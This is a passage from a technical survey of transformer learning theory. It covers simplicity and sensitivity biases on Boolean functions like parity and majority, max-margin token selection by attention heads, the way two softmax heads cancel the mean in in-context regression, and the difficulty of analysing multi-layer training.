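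The logarithm comes from the softmax. If a small change to the QK weights moves every attention score by at most 0.01, the attention weights move by at most 0.02 in total, whether the input has ten tokens or a million. A longer input therefore adds few functions that differ noticeably from the ones a head could already compute. The proof counts them with a covering number $\mathcal{N}$, the size of the smallest collection of functions that comes within $\varepsilon$ of everything the model can compute on $m$ examples. For ReLU blocks and inputs of $T$ tokens, up to constants and smaller factors,

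$$\log \mathcal{N} \lesssim c^{O(L)} \cdot \frac{d^2 B^2}{\varepsilon^2} \cdot \log(mT)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width, $c$ the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector, and $B$ a combination of other limits on the weights.

This small class still contains functions that depend on only $s$ of the $T$ tokens. A head can attend almost equally to the $s$ relevant positions, and the feed-forward block can then compute, for example, the parity of those tokens from their average, as in the earlier one-head construction. An arbitrary function of $s$ bits may need several heads and a much larger feed-forward block. Edelman and colleagues call this way of representing sparse functions "sparse variable creation".

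They tested how the number of examples needed grows with $T$ by training transformers on the AND of three hidden bits among $T$ random bits. Each label gives at most one bit of information about which three matter. For $T = 400$ there are about 10.6 million possible triples, so any method needs at least 24 examples, and doubling $T$ raises that minimum by three. The transformers needed more, but the number they needed grew more slowly than $T$. In sample runs at $T = 400$, a model overfitted with 100 examples and learned the function with 200.

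The theorem limits how much a model with small weights can overfit, but it does not show that training keeps the weights small or favours sparse functions over others in the class. If training also adjusts the positional encodings freely, the logarithm of $T$ in the bound could become $T$.

### Low average sensitivity

An earlier section used average sensitivity, the expected number of input bits whose flip would change the answer, to prove a limit on one-layer models. Parity has average sensitivity $n$ because every flip changes the answer. For majority on three bits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and two flips do for each of the other six strings, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. On longer strings, a flip can change the majority only when the vote is within one bit of a tie. The probability of such a close vote shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and flipping any one of about half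 the bits then changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$. OR on three bits has an average sensitivity of 0.75, so a bias toward low sensitivity would favour OR over parity in the opening example.

Average sensitivity also measures how much of a function consists of large parities. With bits written as ±1, a parity is a product of bits, and any function is a weighted sum of parities. Its average sensitivity is the sum of each squared weight times the number of bits in that parity. Three-bit majority equals $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3$, so its average sensitivity is again $\tfrac14(1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5$.

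Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers that had no causal mask to LSTMs, older networks that read tokens one at a time and update a memory. They first tested untrained networks. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity far more often than LSTMs did. With the smaller weights normally used to start training, sensitivity was low for both and somewhat lower for transformers.

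They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with coin-flip labels until the networks fitted every label. No rule connects these strings to their labels, so a network's answers on other strings reflect only its bias. The transformers again ended with lower sensitivity. The two experiments support each other if training acts roughly like drawing random weights until some fit the data. Other researchers have found this to be a fair approximation for several architectures.

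With 30,000 examples, transformers could not learn the parity of 40 bits, but they learned the parity of four hidden bits among 40 even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs learned the full parity but only memorised the training data for the hidden one. This fits the sensitivity account, since the hidden parity has an average sensitivity of only 4. But Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success. On two sentiment-classification datasets, they also did not find that transformers consistently ended with lower sensitivity.

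### Why parity is hard to find

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) connects sensitivity to the shape of the training loss. Its theorem covers transformers that have no causal mask, any fixed number of heads and layers, and a width more than 12 times the number of layers.

When a head averages over $n$ positions, flipping one bit moves its output by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the model has to turn this small movement into the opposite answer. Layer normalisation can magnify it, as it did for a narrow majority in an earlier section. Hahn and Rofin prove that a constant $C$, which depends on the size of the weights, times the average squared magnification must be at least

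$$\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

where $\mathrm{as}_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity on inputs of $n$ bits and $H$ is the number of heads. For majority this does not grow with $n$. For parity it grows almost like $\sqrt{n}$, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification.

Heavy magnification makes a model fragile. As a simplified example, suppose a model counts the ones in 1,000 bits from an average in which each 1 has the value 1 and each 0 has the value 0. If an update changes the value of each 0 to 0.01, the model counts 505 ones when there are 500. The count is off by about five for almost every string, so nearly all the parity answers become wrong. The majority answer changes only when the true count is just short of a majority, which happens for about one string in eight.

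The theorem measures this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the model's output when all its weights, apart from the positional encodings, take a small random step. For a wide model that computes parity with outputs of ±1, the sharpness approaches 1 as strings get longer, however small the step, which is the change that would result if every output became 0. Weights that compute parity are therefore surrounded mostly by weights that compute something else, so gradient descent has little to guide it toward them. For majority, the theorem gives no lower bound above zero.

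Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the theorem describes the loss, not the path training takes, but their experiments are consistent with it. They trained models on lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts each. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for majority it stayed orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. On 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. When the model wrote out the running parity one bit at a time, each step had low sensitivity, and sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300.

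Theorems about long strings cannot explain some failures on short ones. Altabaa and colleagues trained a causally masked model with four layers and four heads on 8-bit parity. Its accuracy stayed between 50% and 59% even on its 65,536 training examples, although only 256 different 8-bit strings exist. They conclude that the obstacle was optimisation. Yet Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned parity up to 20 bits, and 39 of Hahn and Rofin's runs converged at 25 bits. The setups differ in the mask, the positional encoding and the training procedure, and none of these papers isolates the cause. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether their account extends to causally masked models.

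Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee success either. The account makes predictions for nine of the tasks that Altabaa and colleagues studied and is right about six. Training failed on the other three, although the account had not predicted difficulty. One of those three tasks is to compute the parity of two or three bits whose positions the input specifies.

Hidden parities are hard to learn partly because the learner has to search for the right bits. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 bits out of 40, and about 75 million ways to choose 5 out of 100. The minimum number of examples rises only from 17 to 27, but known results on gradient-based learning imply that the number of training steps grows much faster. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results for 5 bits out of 100. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments on hidden parities, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length from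 64 bits upwards.

### Indifference to order

Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, analysed one transformer block without residual connections or layer normalisation, in the limit of infinitely many heads of infinite size. In this limit, training reduces to regression with a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The kernel splits every target function into components, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. Learning a component takes about $\sigma^2/\lambda$ examples, where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in training.

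Shuffling all the tokens except the last leaves the kernel unchanged, because no weight is tied to a particular position and the positional vectors start as independent random draws. If shuffling also leaves the data distribution unchanged, components that shuffling turns into one another have the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues sum to about 1, so an eigenvalue shared by many components must be small.

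Shuffling an input of 1,000 tokens doesn't change the number of ones, so that function can have an eigenvalue near 1. The value of one particular token belongs to a family of about 1,000 functions, so its eigenvalue is at most about 1/1,000. Functions of particular pairs of tokens belong to a family of about 500,000. In general, the number of examples needed to learn a component that depends on $k$ particular positions among $L$ grows at least like $L^k$. Lavie and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for softmax attention and found that they followed these limits closely for $k = 0$ and $k = 1$.

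The infinite limit leaves out representation learning, in which a network of ordinary size changes its internal features to suit the task. This may be why the result conflicts with Edelman and colleagues' experiments. In the limit, the number of examples needed to find three hidden bits should grow at least in proportion to the input length, but their transformers needed fewer than that. A network that learns which positions to attend to can need fewer examples than one that treats all positions alike.

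The argument also depends on the positional encoding. Random, independent position vectors keep the model symmetric under shuffling at initialization, but training them can break the symmetry. Sinusoidal encodings give nearby positions similar vectors, so shuffling changes the kernel and the argument no longer applies directly. Natural language is not symmetric under shuffling either, although Lavie and colleagues found that the simplest correlations between tokens in WikiText-2 are approximately symmetric. They did not examine the higher-order correlations an induction head would need.

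The table compares the three properties on functions of $n$ bits. The last column combines the experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues with those by Kövér and colleagues from the opening section.

| Function | Bits that matter | Average sensitivity | Ignores order? | Did transformers learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | all $n$ | about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ | yes | yes, at 100 bits |
| Parity | all $n$ | $n$ | yes | up to 20 bits, not at 40 |
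| One particular bit | 1 | 1 | no | yes, up to 700 bits |
| Parity of 4 hidden bits | 4 | 4 | no | yes, at 40 bits |

Sensitivity fits all four rows. Sparse dependence leaves the success on majority unexplained, and indifference to order does not separate majority from parity.

### When the bias hurts

A bias toward simple functions helps when the target is simple. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied a case where this bias leads to the wrong function. They computed each label from a clean string, flipped some of the string's bits at random, trained on the damaged strings, and tested on clean ones.

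Suppose the label is the AND of two bits and the noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. If a damaged string reads 11, the chance that the original was also 11 is 0.49, so the better guess is 0. Always predicting 0 is therefore best on damaged strings, with an error rate of 25%, compared with 25.5% for AND. On clean strings, AND is always right, while always predicting 0 is still wrong 25% of the time.

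Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are exceptions, because for them the true function is also the best predictor from damaged inputs. Transformers did well on majority. With 2,000 examples and modest noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at finding a majority of three or five hidden bits. On 3,200 random functions of a few hidden bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on damaged inputs but usually failed on clean ones.

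That failure is weak evidence against the bias, because any method that minimised the error on damaged strings would make the same mistake. Peters and colleagues therefore built a target function that is almost as accurate on damaged strings as a much simpler alternative. The transformers learned the simpler function. When Peters and colleagues added a penalty for low sensitivity, transformers could learn the target, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. LSTMs also failed, because they memorised the training data. These effects require fairly high noise rates, which natural data may not reach.

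*Sometimes less is more* compares a three-block transformer with a causal mask to a plain three-layer feed-forward network. Each feature in the data is the parity of a hidden half of $d$ bits. With 10,000 training steps and 8,000 examples, both networks learned features of up to 16 bits. With ten times as much data, the feed-forward network reached 22 bits, but the transformer got worse. With fresh examples at every step, the transformer failed beyond 10 bits.

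The transformer's problem was mostly that it learned slowly. At 18 bits and 80,000 examples, it reached only 50.6% accuracy on its own training data, but it learned the same feature perfectly when the number of training steps grew with the data. Some slowdown remained at 22 bits, where training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps.

In another experiment, the networks could predict the label imperfectly from five short parities, which each matched it 60% of the time, or perfectly from one longer parity. If the five short parities make independent errors, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, neither network learned to use a longer parity of 10 or more bits unless the short ones had only two bits each. Unlimited data helped the feed-forward network but often made the transformer worse.

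The transformer did better than the feed-forward networks when data was scarce. On a harder mixture of five features, the smallest transformer reached about 78% with 8,000 examples, far above any of the feed-forward networks. But the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward network at the same width setting, and only the transformer used dropout and weight decay. The comparison therefore doesn't show that attention alone caused the differences.

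### More heads and more layers

The theoretical accounts treat added heads and layers differently:

| Account | Model | Effect of more heads | Effect of more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few relevant tokens | softmax, limited weights | bound grows like a power of the number of heads | bound grows exponentially, unless no matrix stretches vectors |
| Low sensitivity | no causal mask, width above 12 × layers | none in the limit of long strings | almost none in that limit |
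| Indifference to order | one block, infinitely many heads | moves a finite model toward the limit | not tested in the paper |

A growing bound in the first row means a weaker guarantee, not necessarily a weaker bias. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) improves on this type of result. In its bounds, the excess error shrinks like $1/m$ with $m$ examples, instead of the $1/\sqrt{m}$ typical of older analyses, and the leading constant grows in proportion to the number of heads. These bounds also measure how many functions a model can fit, not which of them training reaches.

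For sensitivity, a single layer is a special case, because a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot even represent parity on long strings. Hahn and Rofin's constant $C$ contains an exponential factor that depends on the QK weights of every layer after the first, so a model with several layers can be far more sensitive at a given length than a one-layer model with weights of the same size. Depth may therefore delay the effect to longer strings, but it does not remove it.

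The experiments show no sign that adding heads or layers reverses the preference. For example, Kövér and colleagues' models all learned majority and failed on parity, however many layers and heads they had. There is some evidence that depth weakens the preference when data are scarce. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of 4 hidden bits among 40, and some of the deeper ones memorised the data when given 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

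It is less clear whether heads or layers affect the harm from simplicity. Peters and colleagues pooled runs with randomly chosen settings, which hides the effect of any single setting. *Sometimes less is more* increased width and heads together and varied depth only in preliminary runs, where depth helped much less than width.

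## How training one head differs from training several

A preference for simple functions narrows down what training produces, but many weight settings can compute the same function. Theorists have worked out which settings gradient descent approaches in small attention models, mostly ones with a single head. For in-context linear regression, the best-understood task, adding a second head changes which settings gradient descent approaches.

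### One head learns to select a token

In logistic regression, if a straight line can separate two classes of points, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so under gradient descent the weights grow without bound. Their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the line that stays as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. This is a standard example of implicit bias, because many lines separate the classes and gradient descent converges to a particular one.

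Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, prove a similar result for one softmax head. Their model classifies an input as positive or negative by the sign of

$$f(X) = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(p \cdot k_t)}{\sum_j \exp(p \cdot k_j)}$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of token $t$, $k_t$ is its key, $p$ is the query and $v$ is an output vector. Training changes only $p$, while $v$ stays fixed, which is the reverse of the frozen-QK models. Each token has a score $\gamma_t = Y\,(v \cdot x_t)$, where $Y$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. The score measures how strongly reading that token pushes the model toward the right answer.

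Since $f$ is a weighted average, the loss is lowest when all the attention goes to the token with the highest score. Softmax never gives one token exactly all the attention, so $p$ keeps growing, as in logistic regression. To find its direction, write $p = Ru$, where $u$ has length 1. The attention that leaks to an ignored token $t$ is about $e^{-R\,u \cdot (k_{\text{sel}} - k_t)}$, where $k_{\text{sel}}$ is the key of the selected token. When $R$ is large, the ignored token with the smallest gap $u \cdot (k_{\text{sel}} - k_t)$ accounts for nearly all the leakage. The best direction therefore makes the smallest gap as large as possible, which is the same as solving

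$$\min \lVert p \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot (k_{\text{sel}} - k_t) \ge 1$$

for every ignored token $t$ in every training input. The solution is a maximum-margin separator, but it separates selected tokens from ignored ones, not positive inputs from negative ones.

For example, suppose the selected token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the ignored tokens have the keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The solution is $p \approx (-0.10, 0.99)$, which scores the selected token higher than the ignored tokens by 1 and 1.1, respectively, and gives it 59% of the attention. Multiplying $p$ by 10 raises that share above 99.99%.

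### When gradient descent gets there

The argument above concerns the best $p$ of each length. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that, as the length grows, the direction of this $p$ approaches the maximum-margin solution whenever each input has a single best token. Their proof that gradient descent converges from any starting point covers only one training input whose ignored tokens all have the same score.

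Without equal scores, the starting point can decide which token the head selects. Suppose the only training input has three tokens with keys −1, 0 and 1 and scores 3, 0 and 1, and $p$ is a single number. Gradient descent from $p = 0$ makes $p$ more and more negative until the head selects the first token, which is the best one. At $p = 2$, the third token already gets 87% of the attention, the second 12% and the first 2%. Most of the remaining attention is on the second token, which has a lower score than the third, so gradient descent raises $p$ further and the head ends up selecting the third token. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to such locally best selections if it starts close enough to them, and that the direction of $p$ is again the maximum-margin one for the selected tokens.

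*Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that convergence from any starting direction also holds with many training inputs. The proof still requires the ignored tokens in each input to have equal scores, and the tokens must also be nearly orthogonal. In the paper's example, they are nearly orthogonal when the vectors have about $n^2T^2$ dimensions for $n$ inputs of $T$ tokens. For 1,000 inputs of 100 tokens, that is ten billion dimensions, ignoring constants.

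Under these conditions, they give a rate for normalised gradient descent, in which every step has the same length. After $t$ steps, the cosine of the angle between the QK weights and the maximum-margin solution is within order $t^{-3/4}$ of 1. The attention on ignored tokens shrinks exponentially. (They state the same rate for the distance between the two directions, but the bound on the cosine implies only $t^{-3/8}$ for that distance.)

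### Training the output weights as well

These theorems depend heavily on the fixed output vector, because it determines which token is best. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a one-head model that has to recognise strings containing a particular symbol $s$ from an alphabet of $d$ symbols, without knowing $s$ in advance. The output vector holds one number per symbol, and the model outputs a weighted average of the numbers for the symbols present, minus 1. The target is +1 if the string contains $s$ and −1 otherwise, so the number for $s$ has to be about 2 and the others about 0. No fixed output vector has that form for every $s$, so for some $s$ no attention weights can make the error small.

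They prove that training only the output weights also fails, even with up to order $\sqrt d$ heads, provided the output weights are not too large. Taking one gradient step on the attention weights and then training the output weights also fails for some $s$. Training succeeds for every $s$ if it takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, and then continues on the output weights. The order matters because the gradient for the attention weights depends on differences between the output weights. Until the output weights distinguish $s$ from the other symbols, that gradient contains no useful signal about $s$.

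In experiments with 50 symbols, accuracy was 50% when Han and Ghoshdastidar trained only the attention, 86% when they trained only the output weights, and 100% with the three-phase schedule. The schedule matched ordinary joint training on five of six tasks. The exception was recognising strings that contain both of two symbols, which took four heads. On that task, accuracy was 93% with the schedule, 94% with attention-only training, and 99% with joint training. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some of the four heads may have favoured a target symbol from the start because of their random output weights. If so, the order of training may matter less when a layer has more heads.

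Vasudeva and colleagues prove that joint training can still reach maximum-margin selection, but the guarantee is much weaker. Each input has two tokens with random Gaussian vectors, and the relevant one tends to be larger. The vectors must have at least on the order of $n^4$ dimensions for $n$ inputs. After $t$ training steps, the gap between the cosine and 1 shrinks as $1/\log t$, up to a small fixed error, instead of $t^{-3/4}$. Ignoring constants, after a million steps $1/\log t$ is 0.07, while $t^{-3/4}$ is 0.00003.

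Part of the slowdown comes from the step sizes. Because the loss is no longer smooth, the proof uses steps for the attention weights that shrink in proportion to $1/t$. The size of those weights then grows like $\log t$ instead of $t$, so the head takes much longer to concentrate on one token.

The output vector also ends up with a good margin, here between positive and negative inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues write in their introduction that its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, but their theorem guarantees a margin of at least a quarter of the largest possible one in the limit of long training.

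### Training the embeddings

The head also needs embeddings that distinguish important tokens from unimportant ones. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, train the embeddings and the query of the same kind of model, again with $v$ fixed. They prove that one gradient step moves each token's embedding along $v$ in proportion to the token's signed frequency, which is its count in positive inputs minus its count in negative inputs, divided by the total number of tokens. If "great" occurs 30 times in positive reviews and 10 times in negative ones, in 100 reviews of 20 words each, its signed frequency is 0.01.

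They then freeze the embeddings and train the query. Each input must contain exactly one important token, meaning one that occurs only with that input's label, and all other tokens must be equally common under both labels. If the query's direction converges, the head selects every important token, and the direction is the maximum-margin one for the selected tokens. The head may also select some unimportant tokens unless the data meet a further condition. Unlike Tarzanagh and colleagues' result for many inputs, this one does not require training to start near the solution.

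However, the theorem's conditions require vectors with about $10^{89}$ dimensions even for ten inputs of ten tokens. The two-layer models that Wu and colleagues trained on film and business reviews are better evidence that the picture is realistic. In those models, the words most typical of positive or negative reviews also got more attention and aligned more strongly with $v$.

A trained head can learn to average several tokens instead of selecting one. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a head whose attention depends only on position. The target averages the tokens at $K$ fixed positions and then applies a linear map, with or without a ReLU. Gradient descent on both the attention and value weights learns this average, and the error above the noise shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps.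 The theorem assumes random Gaussian input vectors and unlimited data.

### In-context regression with one head

In in-context linear regression, the input is a list of $L$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a query $x_q$. Each $y_i$ is $\beta \cdot x_i$ plus noise, where $\beta$ is a hidden vector that changes from list to list. The model must predict the answer for $x_q$ from the list, with its weights fixed.

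He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer attention-only softmax models on lists of 40 examples with five-number vectors. They used ordinary random initial weights and trained all the matrices. Every head settled into the same form. Its QK weights compare the query only with the vectors $x_i$, and its OV weights copy only the answers $y_i$. If $s_i = x_i \cdot x_q$ is the score of example $i$, a head is described by two numbers, $\omega$ and $\mu$, and outputs

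$$\mu \sum_i \alpha_i y_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\omega s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\omega s_j)}$$

This is a kernel regressor, which averages the known answers and gives more weight to examples that resemble the query. A model with one head learned $\omega \approx 0.52$ and $\mu \approx 1.42$. In a model with two heads, one head learned $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, and the other learned $\omega \approx -0.13$ and $\mu \approx -3.5$.

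To see why the solutions differ, suppose $\omega$ is small. Then $\exp(\omega s_i)$ is about $1 + \omega s_i$, and the denominator is about $L(1 + \omega \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the mean score. The attention weights are therefore

$$\alpha_i \approx \frac{1}{L}\big(1 + \omega(s_i - \bar s)\big)$$

and the head outputs

$$\mu \bar y + \frac{\mu\omega}{L} \sum_i y_i (s_i - \bar s)$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean answer. The second term is useful. If we start with the guess $\hat\beta = 0$ and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error over the examples, after subtracting the mean from the $x_i$, we get $\hat\beta = \frac{\eta}{L}\sum_i y_i (x_i - \bar x)$. Its prediction for the query is the second term with $\eta = \mu\omega$. He and colleagues call this debiased gradient descent, because of the subtracted mean.

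The first term, $\mu\bar y$, is the same for every query. The useful term is large enough only if $\mu$ is about $1/\omega$, so a small $\omega$ makes the error from $\mu\bar y$ large. A larger $\omega$ reduces this error but concentrates attention on fewer examples, which averages out less noise.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, found that the best compromise for long lists is $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of each vector. For $d = 5$ this is 0.45, close to the learned value. At this $\omega$, the squared attention weights sum to about $e/L$, compared with $1/L$ for equal weights. The head therefore averages out noise about as well as an equal average over $L/e$ examples, or about 15 of the 40.

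### Two heads cancel the mean

A second head with $-\omega$ and $-\mu$ removes the problem. The difference between the attention weights of the two heads is

$$\alpha_i(\omega) - \alpha_i(-\omega) \approx \frac{2\omega}{L}(s_i - \bar s)$$

so $\mu\bar y$ cancels and only the gradient step remains, now with $\eta = 2\omega\mu$. The terms in $\omega^2$ cancel too. With three examples whose scores are 1, 0 and −1 and $\omega = 0.13$, the first head's attention weights are 0.377, 0.331 and 0.291, and the second head's are the same numbers in reverse order. Their differences are 0.086, 0 and −0.086, and the approximation gives 0.087, 0 and −0.087.

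The pair avoids this compromise because its $\omega$ can be arbitrarily small if $\mu$ is raised to match. Using an approximation to the loss that becomes accurate for long lists, He et al. prove that this solution is the best among models with heads of both signs and equal $|\omega|$. The best $\eta$ for their data is 0.88, and the trained pair had 0.89.

The loss also explains how training finds the cancellation. It contains a term proportional to the square of the sum of the $\mu$ values, which penalizes the model for passing on the mean answer. Gradient descent therefore pushes this sum toward zero. With only one head, the sum can be zero only if $\mu = 0$, and then the model always predicts zero.

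In this solution, the QK weights shrink toward zero and attention becomes almost uniform, whereas in the maximum-margin theorems the weights grow without limit and attention concentrates on one token. Part of this difference comes from the task, because classification with one relevant token favors selecting that token, while regression favors averaging. Comparing single-head and multi-head training within regression is cleaner because only the number of heads changes.

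### How much the second head helps

He and colleagues' approximate loss predicts that, in the setting of their experiments, the best single head has an error of about 0.27 above the noise and the best pair of heads about 0.12. These figures are rough because the lists have only 40 examples. In the experiments, the single-head model did worse than the multi-head models, whose error matched that of the gradient step.

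The best possible method, ridge regression with the right penalty, still does better. For long lists and vectors, He and colleagues prove an upper bound on the ratio of the two errors. The bound is about 2.1 with their noise level and eight examples per dimension.

Adding heads beyond two barely changed the combined predictor. In the four-head model, one head was positive, two were negative and shared the opposite role, and the fourth had weights near zero. On this task, a theorem about two heads therefore transfers to more heads, unlike a theorem about one head.

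### Why linear attention was the better guide

Theorists had already proved that one head of linear attention, which removes the softmax, learns a step of gradient descent on this task. A linear head can do this because it gives example $i$ the weight $s_i/L$, with no constant part, so it has no mean answer to cancel. A pair of opposed softmax heads with small $\omega$ behaves almost the same way. He et al. show that $2H$ softmax heads can approximate any $H$ linear heads when the token vectors average to zero.

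| Model | Weight on the answer $y_i$ | Solution | Error on lists longer than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax head | $\mu\alpha_i$, never changes sign | kernel regressor, $\omega \approx 1/\sqrt d$ | keeps falling |
| Two or more softmax heads | about $\frac{2\omega\mu}{L}(s_i - \bar s)$ | gradient step with the mean subtracted | keeps falling |
| One linear head | proportional to $s_i/L$ | gradient step | rises |

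The last column shows where linear attention misleads. A linear head trained on 40 examples has the factor 1/40 built into its weights, so with 80 examples its sum and its prediction are about twice as large. Softmax adjusts to the number of examples because it divides by a total that grows with the list. The exponential matters less than this division. When He and colleagues replaced it with other functions, such as $1 + \tanh(x)$, and kept the division, two heads again split into a positive and a negative one, with effective step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01.

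### Specialised heads

A theorem about several heads can still describe single-head behaviour if each head has its own task. Chen and colleagues study lists in which each answer has several parts, or tasks, and each task depends on a different hidden vector. They assume at least as many heads as tasks and initial weights that already line up with the tasks. Training then has three phases. First the loss falls slowly while each head begins to specialise slightly in one task. Then each task is suddenly taken over by one head and the loss drops. Finally the weights converge.

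Each head becomes the best single head for its task, which is the kernel regressor with $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the dimension of that task. With $H$ heads and $H$ tasks, the best single-head model has $H$ times the error of the multi-head model. He and colleagues found that a model with more heads than tasks learns a gradient step for each task instead. With somewhat fewer heads than tasks, individual heads served several tasks. Applying such a theorem therefore requires knowing how many tasks a layer's heads share, which is hard to determine for a language model.

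Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, study how attention heads specialise when a model must find and output one relevant token among noise. The relevant token contains a hidden signal, for example a fixed direction plus a second direction whose sign varies from input to input. The model averages the outputs of its heads. All heads first align with the fixed direction, which takes a number of examples proportional to the vector length $D$. They specialise later, after about $D \log D$ examples, when some turn toward the positive version of the second direction and others toward the negative. With several varying directions, the heads learn those with the largest variance first.

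### Redundant heads

An extra head is harmless in the regression task, because training can set its output to zero. In Sagitova and colleagues' task, a head that does not match the current input still does harm after training. Suppose there are five tokens and two heads, one that attends to a signal and one that attends to its opposite. If the relevant token carries the signal, the first head puts all its weight on that token. The second head's attention weights must still sum to one, so it might spread them evenly over the four irrelevant tokens. Averaging the two heads gives the relevant token a weight of one half and each of the others one eighth.

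Giving each head a fixed output weight does not solve this, because the second head is the relevant one when the token carries the opposite signal. Sagitova and colleagues prove that when both a signal and its opposite can occur, the error of softmax heads stays above a fixed positive level, however strong the signal is. The error approaches zero for strong signals if a constant in the softmax denominator lets a head output almost nothing. Another remedy is to normalise all heads together, so that the heads with the highest scores dominate. Sagitova and colleagues note that in a full transformer, value matrices and feed-forward blocks may remove some of the noise that their model cannot.

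Extra heads can still help training. In simulations with eight heads, the heads sometimes split unevenly at first between a direction and its opposite, but some then switched from one to the other until the split was even.

### Learning to reason in steps

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to find paths in a tree if the model writes down intermediate steps. The prompt gives the root, a goal node and the tree's arcs, listed in random order as parent-child pairs. One head can find the path from the goal up to the root by repeatedly looking up the arc whose child is the current node.

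Finding the path from the root down to the goal is harder because a node can have several children. Suppose node 1 is the root with children 2 and 3, node 2 has children 4 and 5, and the goal is 5. From node 1, the model cannot determine whether to go to 2 or 3. So it first writes the upward path, 5 to 2 to 1, and then reverses it to get 1 to 2 to 5.

Yang and colleagues use two heads for this. The first finds the next arc, and the second writes a marker for the current stage, which switches when the path reaches the root. The marker determines whether the first head looks in the prompt or in the path the model has already written. Yang and colleagues do not prove that one head would fail.

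Starting from QK weights of zero, gradient descent makes the training error as small as desired, and the trained model also works on trees outside the training set. The theorem assumes orthogonal node embeddings and training on perfect binary trees of one depth. The value weights are fixed in advance so that the first head can output only nodes and the second only stage markers. Training therefore determines where each head attends but not its role, although Yang and colleagues describe the heads as learning to specialise autonomously.

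### A second layer in place of a second head

All of these multi-head results, including the regression result, are for a single layer. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the first head can attend equally to all examples and write $-\mu\bar y$ into an empty slot at the query's position. The second head, with a small $\omega$, adds $\mu\bar y + \frac{\mu\omega}{L}\sum_i y_i(s_i - \bar s)$ to the same slot. The mean answer cancels, leaving the gradient step that a one-layer model needs two heads to compute. So although training leads a one-layer, one-head model to the kernel regressor, a deeper model with one head per layer need not learn it.

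## What is known about training several layers

The two-layer regression model at the end of the last section can represent the solution that cancels the mean answer, but gradient descent may not find it. Training is much harder to analyse with two layers than with one, because the second layer's heads compute their queries, keys and values from the first layer's output, which keeps changing as the first layer trains.

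### Why depth resists proof

Induction shows the difficulty. Let $a$ measure how strongly a first-layer head prefers the previous position, and let $b$ measure how strongly a second-layer head prefers positions whose copied token matches the current one. The two heads find the next token only if both preferences exist, so when both are small the loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_0 - c\,ab$$

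for some positive constant $c$. The slope of the loss in $b$ is $-ca$, and the slope in $a$ is $-cb$. At $a = b = 0$ both slopes are zero, so gradient descent would change neither. A proof has to follow the two together, and every further layer adds more quantities that depend on each other in this way.

Training two sets of weights together is hard to analyze even in a single layer. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, study a one-layer model that learns to decide whether the first and last tokens of a string are equal. They name the coupled updates of its attention and output weights as a key difficulty. In their proof, the attention weights grow quickly and then almost stop, after which the output weights slowly approach a maximum-margin direction. They can analyze this second stage only because the attention weights barely change during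 it. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that all the weights stay close to their starting values.

### How existing proofs avoid the problem

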